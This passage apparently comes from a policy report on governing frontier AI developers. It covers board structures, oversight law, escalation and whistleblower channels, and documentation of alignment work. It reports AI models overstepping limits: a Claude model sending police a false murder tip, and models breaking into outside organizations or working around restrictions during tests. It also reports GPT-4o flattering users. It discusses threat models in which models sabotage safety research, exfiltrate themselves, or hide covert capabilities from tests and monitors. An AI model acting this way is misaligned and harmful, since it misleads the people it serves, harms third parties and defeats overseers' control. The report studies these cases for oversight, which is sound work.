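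The trust can also lose its majority on the board by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the offering. The trust controlled four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investor. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive could have broken the tie.

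Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust depends on the consent of the people whose decisions it is meant to check. Most of the employees have a large financial stake in the company, as do the founders, although each founder has pledged to give away 80% of theirs.

Trustees may also not be fully independent of management. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason to be lenient with the company, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would remove much of the temptation and have few drawbacks.

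The four trustees in late October were the physicist Stubbs, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of a global health charity and a security think tank. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a great deal about proving to a regulator that a product is safe, but neither member is an alignment researcher, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's own staff tell them.

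Anthropic's directors also have a different legal duty from OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, including in safety decisions. No attorney general has a special agreement to enforce this duty. Delaware law leaves enforcement to shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, which would have been worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. The offering has therefore made such lawsuits much easier to bring, although an investor could also sue by arguing that the company had given too little weight to profit.

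Meta had no comparable body in 2025. Its board handled risk mainly through an audit committee that was also responsible for financial reporting. Mark Zuckerberg was chairman and chief executive and held about three fifths of the votes, so he could replace any director who opposed him. Directors in that position can advise and ask questions, but they cannot really hold back a model that the chief executive wants to release. A law requiring Meta to set up a safety committee would change who reads the reports, but Zuckerberg could still replace the committee's members.

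### Directors' duty to oversee central risks

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts already impose a general duty of oversight on directors. This duty comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients, and shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The judge approved a small settlement but accepted that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information.

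In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court settled what a shareholder has to prove to hold directors liable for failed oversight. The directors must have utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* had called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

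Shareholders' chances improved in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Bacteria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company complied with many food safety rules, and its managers had received worrying test results. But the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure for hearing about such results. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. It reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that directors must at least try to monitor it.

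Courts could plausibly treat misalignment the same way at a company whose main product is a frontier model, but the duty of oversight has gaps. Successful claims have mostly involved breaches of law, and in 2009 a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages. A developer that releases a misaligned model may have taken a bad risk without breaking any law. SB 53 narrows this gap, perhaps unintentionally. A developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks California law, so directors who never ask whether the company follows its framework are at greater risk of liability.

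The duty is also easy to satisfy. A board that creates a committee, puts safety on the agenda every quarter and reads what managers send will almost certainly have made a good-faith effort, even if the reports are poor. Since the claim belongs to the company, any damages compensate it for its own losses. If a model harms outsiders and the company never has to pay for it, there is little to recover.

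### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing litigation is the best-known test of this duty in a case about safety engineering. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A new flight-control program could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor, and that sensor was faulty. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157.

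Shareholders obtained internal board papers and sued. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their main claim against the directors. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true, and the case never went to trial. The shareholders alleged in detail that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They also alleged that the board did not discuss safety regularly, that managers decided for themselves what to tell it, and that employees' safety complaints had no set route to the directors.

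Boeing had safety procedures below board level, and it had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn held that this did not excuse the board from having its own way of monitoring safety. She also found it reasonable to infer that the directors had ignored a warning after the first crash. They treated the crash largely as a public relations problem, and they held their first board call about it more than three weeks later, with attendance optional.

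The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep at least three directors with safety expertise, and to keep the posts of chairman and chief executive separate. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the FAA. The board had already created an aerospace safety committee in 2019, so Boeing now formally had most of what the ruling had found missing.

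In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene reported on Boeing's safety culture. After reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting over 250 interviews, the experts found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Many employees did not understand how the safety management system applied to their work, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the unit that does certification work for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to interfere, but managers could still influence the pay of some of its staff. The month before the report, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts.

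The Boeing case is some evidence that a new committee will not by itself change how engineers and factory workers behave, though nobody knows how the company would have fared without the reforms, and four years may be too short to change a company with well over 100,000 employees. The ombudsperson and the reorganized unit at least reached the people who saw the faults. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a way for directors to hear about a training run from someone who had worked on it.

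### What happened when banks had to have risk committees

Banks offer a better test of a mandate's average effect than a single company does. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their boards, including at least one expert in managing the risks of large firms. (Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.) In the studies of chief risk officers, it was hard to separate the effect of a strong officer from the effect of a bank's existing caution. A mandate helps with this problem because some banks create the committee only to comply.

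*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye, 2021) examines which banks had a risk committee before the law required one, how banks' risk changed after they established one, and, through interviews, what the committees do. Many large and complex banks had set one up voluntarily. Establishing a committee did not lower a bank's risk on average.

Banks that were forced to set up committees may have complied only on paper. Stulz and colleagues offer a different explanation, that even an effective committee need not lower average risk. Banks earn money by taking risks, so shareholders can lose from too little risk as well as too much. A good committee helps the board bring risk closer to the level it wants, which means less risk at some banks and more at others.

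Committees could still reduce harm even if they do not change average risk. Suppose that the right level of risk is 5 on some scale, and that half of all banks are at 7 and the other half at 3. If committees move every bank to 5, the average stays at 5 and a study of average risk finds no effect. But if expected harm grows with the square of the risk, because large failures spread to other firms, average harm falls from (7² + 3²) ÷ 2 = 29 to 5² = 25, or by about 14%.

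The study may also understate what a committee can do. The banks with the most to gain had often created a committee already, so the law mostly affected banks that had seen less use for one. The same could happen with AI, where a mandate would change nothing at OpenAI or Anthropic and might produce a token committee at a developer that never wanted one.

The theory also implies that a committee can increase the risk from misalignment. A committee helps directors reach the level of risk they want, and directors who answer to shareholders may want more risk than the public would accept, since outsiders would bear much of the harm. In the example, if shareholders were best served by a risk of 7 and the public by a risk of 3, a committee serving shareholders would raise risk at a firm that had been at 3. A law that only requires a committee doesn't change the directors' target. The attorneys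 general also tried to change the target when they barred OpenAI's directors from considering profit in safety decisions, and that may matter more than the committee itself.

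## How warnings reach people who can act

Directors can act only on dangers they have heard about, and the first person to see a model misbehave usually works several levels below them. An escalation procedure passes that person's warning up through the following six steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Step | Common failure | Requirement meant to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a sign of misalignment | Nobody examines the model's behaviour until much later | Automatic alerts; a time limit for reviewing test transcripts |
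| That person records it | A remark to a colleague leaves no trace | A short form that does not ask for proof |
| A named person receives it | It goes to a shared inbox, or to the manager whose project it would delay | A recipient outside the project, with a deputy |
| A deadline runs | The recipient keeps waiting for better evidence | A time limit, with a set consequence when it expires |
| Someone decides and logs the decision | Good test scores outweigh a vague warning, and nobody writes down why | Written reasons for overriding a warning |
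| The person who raised it hears back | Silence discourages the next report | Regular updates until the case closes |

If each of the six steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of warnings would complete all six (0.9⁶). A second route to a different recipient would raise this to about 75%, which is a good reason to give staff more than one channel. Adding more routes could not raise it above 90%, because they all depend on somebody noticing the problem.

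The consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the deadline's length. A reluctant manager can ignore a warning if work continues after the deadline, but has a strong reason to read it promptly if work pauses, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts. Pausing for every trivial warning would be very expensive, so a company might pause work only when an overdue warning concerns a training run or release already under way, and send other overdue warnings to the recipient's superior.

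### Anthropic's false tip to the police

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

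Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and shut down the testing process that had produced it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published a report on October 9.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review. Nine days is not very long to work out what a model did and to whom, but Anthropic could have sent a brief notice sooner, since it already knew enough on September 28 to stop the test.

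The longer delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule that staff must escalate a problem within a day of discovering it would not have shortened the first 72 days. Deadlines for reporting incidents to the government have the same weakness if they start at discovery, as California's does. A limit on how long transcripts may go unreviewed would have addressed the main cause, at least for tests on live websites.

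Anthropic began looking through old transcripts in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its own models had broken into three organizations. A larger search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No safety team can read that many, so software, rather than a person, will increasingly be the first to notice a problem. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests first and lower-risk tests, including the one on random websites, last. This order was sensible, but it left a test involving strangers' websites unexamined for weeks.

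Other models may have made similar mistakes during those weeks. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If somebody had noticed the first application within a month or two, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That is fair, but the impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly by luck. Nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the model from sending the email about the tip, but a spam filter caught it and no detective saw it.

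Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might well have missed the false tip, because the Philadelphia test gave the model internet access on purpose.

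In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing how it trains Claude. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Suspending access is the most dependable of these measures, though it makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the report, since California's law probably did not require it to disclose an incident that hurt nobody.

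### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though people at the company had already noticed a problem with it. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged this, so it was a case of misalignment, though a mild one compared with a break-in.

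OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back solely because of testers' negative impressions. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took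 about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave its A/B tests too much weight. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests also included such ratings among their measures, and a model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on a test that uses them. The testers' unease deserved more weight because it did not depend on those ratings.

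OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts about every update, the decision to go ahead was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

A log of earlier warnings would help a company decide whether a tester's doubt is reason enough to delay an update. Suppose testers had doubts about 10 of the last 50 updates, and three of those 10 later caused serious trouble, compared with one of the other 40. The rate of serious trouble would be 30% for the updates that testers doubted and 2.5% for the rest. That difference would justify a delay of several days even if nobody could say what was wrong with the model. A company that logs only well-documented warnings cannot make this calculation.

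OpenAI promised to treat deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. Until then it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Seventeen months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the change was real. But it did so after poor results on two evaluations, so it is still unclear whether a tester's impression could stop a release.

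### Legal protection for people who report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" that lets some employees report anonymously without going through their managers. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. As Kodama and Chen explain, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Its quarterly reports to officers and directors must also cover its responses, and must not go to any officer or director whom an employee has accused.

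These duties cover delivering a warning and giving feedback to the person who sent it, but SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation or making a decision. A warning that arrives just after a quarterly report might not reach the directors for three months, and a developer could finish and release a model in that time. The threshold is also high, so an engineer who sees a rise in silent shortcuts would struggle to describe it as a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Anonymous reporting also offers little reassurance if only four people worked on the training run.

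SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against these employees for raising such concerns with the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees considerably because the company usually holds most of the relevant documents.

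The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

The criticism is persuasive, because the people best placed to notice misalignment may not have risk in their job description. An engineer who maintains the training code may see a fault weeks before the safety team does. Not all of these people work for the developer. The Next Web reports that the incidents in which four Claude models reached the open internet all occurred in evaluations built by an outside partner. Someone at that firm might have spotted the faulty set-up first, but would not count as the developer's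 employee.

Kodama and Chen point out that another California law protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of a statute, whatever their job. Large developers must by law follow their own safety frameworks, so an engineer could safely report that a developer had skipped a promised test. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word. There is still a gap for dangers that break no rule, and many serious dangers will fall into it if the framework promises very little.

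The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers more people, protecting contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also go straight to the authorities. An employer that then punishes someone who reported must prove it had another reason. Kodama and Chen add that since August 2026 these protections have also covered reports of AI Act breaches, for people whose contracts fall under EU law.

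Much of the work on frontier models takes place in California, so the directive will not cover many of the people who train them. The voluntary Code of Practice may cover more of them. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns about systemic risks while working for them and informs the authorities, provided the person has reasonable grounds to think the information is true. The promise covers poor performance reviews and hostile working conditions as well as dismissal, and signatories must remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. A legislature could easily combine California's faster feedback and mandatory reports to directors with Europe's protection of a wider range of people.

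### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on October 9, 2026 that it had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the safety researchers who wrote to its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no details of what they had done. It called this a breach of the high degree of trust its work requires and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

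Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

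Outsiders know too little to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. A researcher can share something with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule. Confidentiality rules are legitimate because details of a security flaw could help an attacker, and a company that cannot rely on its staff to protect those details will show them to fewer people. But a broad confidentiality policy also gives a company grounds to dismiss almost anyone whose frankness has become inconvenient.

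The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed. If they think raising a concern carries a 1% chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $20,000. If the news raises their estimate to 5%, the expected cost becomes $100,000. Someone certain that a model is dangerous will probably speak up anyway. But employees who only feel that it is slightly off, like the GPT-4o testers, may wait, and the company would then lose its earliest warnings.

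The three researchers wrote that they feared this chilling effect, but no one has published a measurement of whether OpenAI's staff now report less. The company could reduce the danger by giving staff examples of what they may and may not tell an outside evaluator.

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, and the European Code's promise concerns information given to authorities, so neither would clearly protect a conversation with METR, even if Korbak's account is entirely correct. A legislature could extend protection to conversations with evaluators the developer has engaged. It could also require a board committee to review the reasons before the company dismisses anyone on the safety team. This review would also help a company that had acted properly, because the remaining staff would have more reason to believe the company.

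### Whether reporting channels increase reports and reduce harm

There is fairly strong evidence that people report more when they are protected. In 2001 Denmark guaranteed air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment when they reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007). There was no control group, but the number of mistakes could not plausibly have risen 60-fold in a year, so most such mistakes must have gone unreported before.

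It is harder to establish whether more reports lead to less harm. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of corporate hotlines, used more than a million reports from about a thousand listed American companies. Companies whose employees made more use of the system had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines in later years. In an earlier summary of the research, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

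In the data, companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits. This is encouraging, because more wrongdoing should lead to more of both. But, as with the banks' risk officers, good management may explain the pattern, so requiring a hotline might achieve less than the pattern suggests. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that hears of a complaint early may settle it quietly without changing anything.

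The evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) analysed nearly six million reports from English hospitals. Hospitals whose staff reported more incidents had fewer legal claims against them, but reporting rates had no clear relationship with death rates. The study doesn't prove that reporting saves lives, but most hospital deaths have little to do with mistakes, so even a useful reporting system might not noticeably change the death rate.

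A rise in reports is ambiguous because the number of reports depends on how often things go wrong and on how often people say so:

reports = faults × share that somebody notices and reports

Suppose a developer's models show 100 faults in a year and staff report 10 of them. The next year the developer introduces a protected reporting channel and better training methods. Faults fall to 60, but staff now report half of them, or 30. Reports have tripled although faults have fallen by 40%. A newspaper or regulator that looked only at the number of reports would conclude that the company had become more dangerous.

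Edmondson (1996) came across this effect in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership and closer teamwork had higher recorded error rates. Interviews suggested that nurses in these units were more willing to discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet for fear of blame. Eight units is a very small sample, but the explanation fits the Danish figures well.

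Reports may increase because staff are speaking up more or because the models are getting worse. A regulator can partly separate these causes by looking at how serious the reported incidents are, since staff can easily keep quiet about a near miss but can seldom hide something as serious as a break-in at another company. If reports of minor incidents rise while serious incidents stay level or fall, staff are probably speaking up more. If both rise, the models may be getting worse. This method works less well for misalignment than for air traffic, because a controller can see on a screen that two aircraft came too close, while a researcher may not recognize a deceptive model.

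## Written records of alignment work and how outsiders check them

A researcher who fails to recognize a deceptive model today may recognize it next year with better methods, if the company has kept the evidence. A log of warnings contains only what somebody thought worth reporting, so a law could also require developers to document their alignment research, including the work that found nothing.

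### What a duty to document could cover

Suppose a developer suspects that training has taught a model to exploit its graders. A full record of the investigation might look like this.

| Part of the record | Example entry | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, written before the test | The model cheats more when it can read the grader's code; equal rates would refute this | Reveals whether the team changed its question after seeing the answer |
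| Methods tried | Prompts, settings and the saved checkpoint | Lets somebody else repeat the test |
| Negative results | Two changes to the reward did not reduce cheating | Shows how many failures lie behind one success |
| Known gaps | No test lasted longer than an hour | Suggests where to look next |
| Reasons for going ahead | The head of research approved internal use over one objection | Shows who accepted which risk |

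Researchers are most likely to leave out negative results, which can badly mislead people. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to its training that don't work, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work on a noisy test. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the team records only the changes that appeared to work, they will look like solutions.

California's SB 53 requires a framework and summaries of risk assessments, but it does not require developers to keep a record of remedies that failed. Most of such a record would not need to be public. An inspector could read it at the developer's offices, and the developer could publish a shorter report based on it.

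### How a record can lower risk

Writing an argument down forces people to check steps that seemed sound in conversation. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed it. METR (2025) asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions the argument most depended on. Before the report was published, METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its own staff about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

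A record also lets other people find mistakes. METR (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. Catching a bad argument is worthwhile even when its conclusion is true, since the company might otherwise reuse the argument for a stronger model.

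Preparing records for an outside reviewer is sometimes enough to uncover an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a set of transcripts its earlier search had missed while gathering material in August to share with METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in at an outside organization, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

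Finally, a dated record shows what a company knew at the time. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to August 20 of that year, and its August 2026 report covers the period to July 15. The July 15 cutoff allowed METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), to examine in November whether the models of that date had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. If the report had no fixed date, Anthropic and METR could have argued about different models without realizing it.

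Records help only if someone reads them. The fourth break-in happened in January 2026, so the transcript existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic found it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the harm may hold the record of what happened and not review it until something external prompts it to. A duty to keep records therefore needs to be paired with either a duty to search them or an outsider who asks for them.

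### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed documents any developer has published about misalignment in its own models. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company.

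The argument divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, in effect:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues that the total is small, partly because severe misalignment across many situations would very probably have shown up already, and because monitoring would probably limit the harm from the other kinds. It rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

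An outsider can check this reasoning without any special access. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) checks it claim by claim and finds several weak points. One is the claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as planning something without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. But much of the evidence for it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. Mowshowitz also points out that "context-dependent" misalignment could include serious cases, such as a model that behaves badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

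A reader can also give considerable weight to a company's admissions of failure, since it has little reason to invent them. The report discloses that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. However, a reader cannot tell whether the list is complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted one incident in full.

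The claims about "Model 2", Anthropic's most capable model at the time, are harder to check. The company used it only internally, so outsiders couldn't try it. In one test, models had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could replace its research staff. The problems come from inside the company, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test or judge whether 85% is the right threshold.

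A reader can learn how Anthropic monitors its models without knowing how well the monitoring works. Software scans a large part of internal use, a second stage filters the results, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week by hand. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. Publishing this was creditable, but it doesn't establish how many real cases the system misses.

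Mowshowitz doubts that the risk ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. If one reader takes "low" to mean a chance of one in a thousand and another takes it to mean one in fifty, both can accept the conclusion and still disagree about whether the company should continue. The ratings are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its safety documentation for Mythos 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low".

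Outside reviewers can partly make up for what the public cannot see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the report's misalignment argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

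Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published its criticisms. This is an easy way to find inconsistencies in 186 pages, but it is not independent evidence on whether Claude is misaligned.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Some claims could take that form now. For example, a developer might predict that its monitoring will catch at least 80% of the sabotage attempts that an outsider plants in its systems. If the outsider planted 50 and the monitoring caught 20, everyone could see that the prediction was wrong.

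### Selective publication, lawyers and lost time

A company that publishes a report chooses what to leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account in August of how much AI was accelerating its research with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

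The public sentence was probably accurate as a best guess. But a doubling was the company's own warning threshold, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to it. They know now because an outsider, METR, saw both versions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

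This is a legitimate reason, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down, although it also suits a company with competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic also asked METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate. A law could require both practices, but they would not satisfy everyone. A letter from Rep. Casar's office calls Anthropic's unwillingness to give members of Congress information about its cybersecurity incidents "deeply concerning".

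Legal caution also affects how these records are worded. Where an engineer might write that nobody knows whether a model is deceiving its testers, a lawyer who expects a lawsuit, or a penalty for a misleading statement, will prefer to say that the company continues to improve its evaluations. One remedy is to let the regulator read an internal record that people harmed by a model could not use in court. The record would probably be more honest, but those people might lose their best evidence. A compromise would keep the researchers' analysis out of court but let courts see the underlying data.

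Documentation also takes time away from research. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If ten researchers each spent four weeks on every edition of a quarterly report, the work would take 160 weeks a year. That equals about three and a half full-time people, or almost a tenth of a 40-person alignment team. AI models could draft much of the text, but if the researchers only skim it, the company loses the benefit of having them think the argument through.

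### Rating what developers write

Independent ratings spare the public from reading hundreds of pages. Among the most detailed is the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, which rated twelve companies' frameworks. It scored each company on weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score comes with supporting quotations and reasons, so a company that disagrees can dispute a particular judgment.

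The total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated an overall "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

The governance criteria cover decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. On these criteria, the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%, the widest gap in the study. This suggests that most companies could greatly improve their written governance by copying one another, without any scientific advance. By contrast, the study found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" throughout the industry, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

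The study grades only what companies write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. A company could therefore raise its score just by editing its framework. A high score also doesn't rule out failures in practice. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies, yet The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats. The study came out in the middle of that period, and even a careful reading of the framework would not have revealed the problem.

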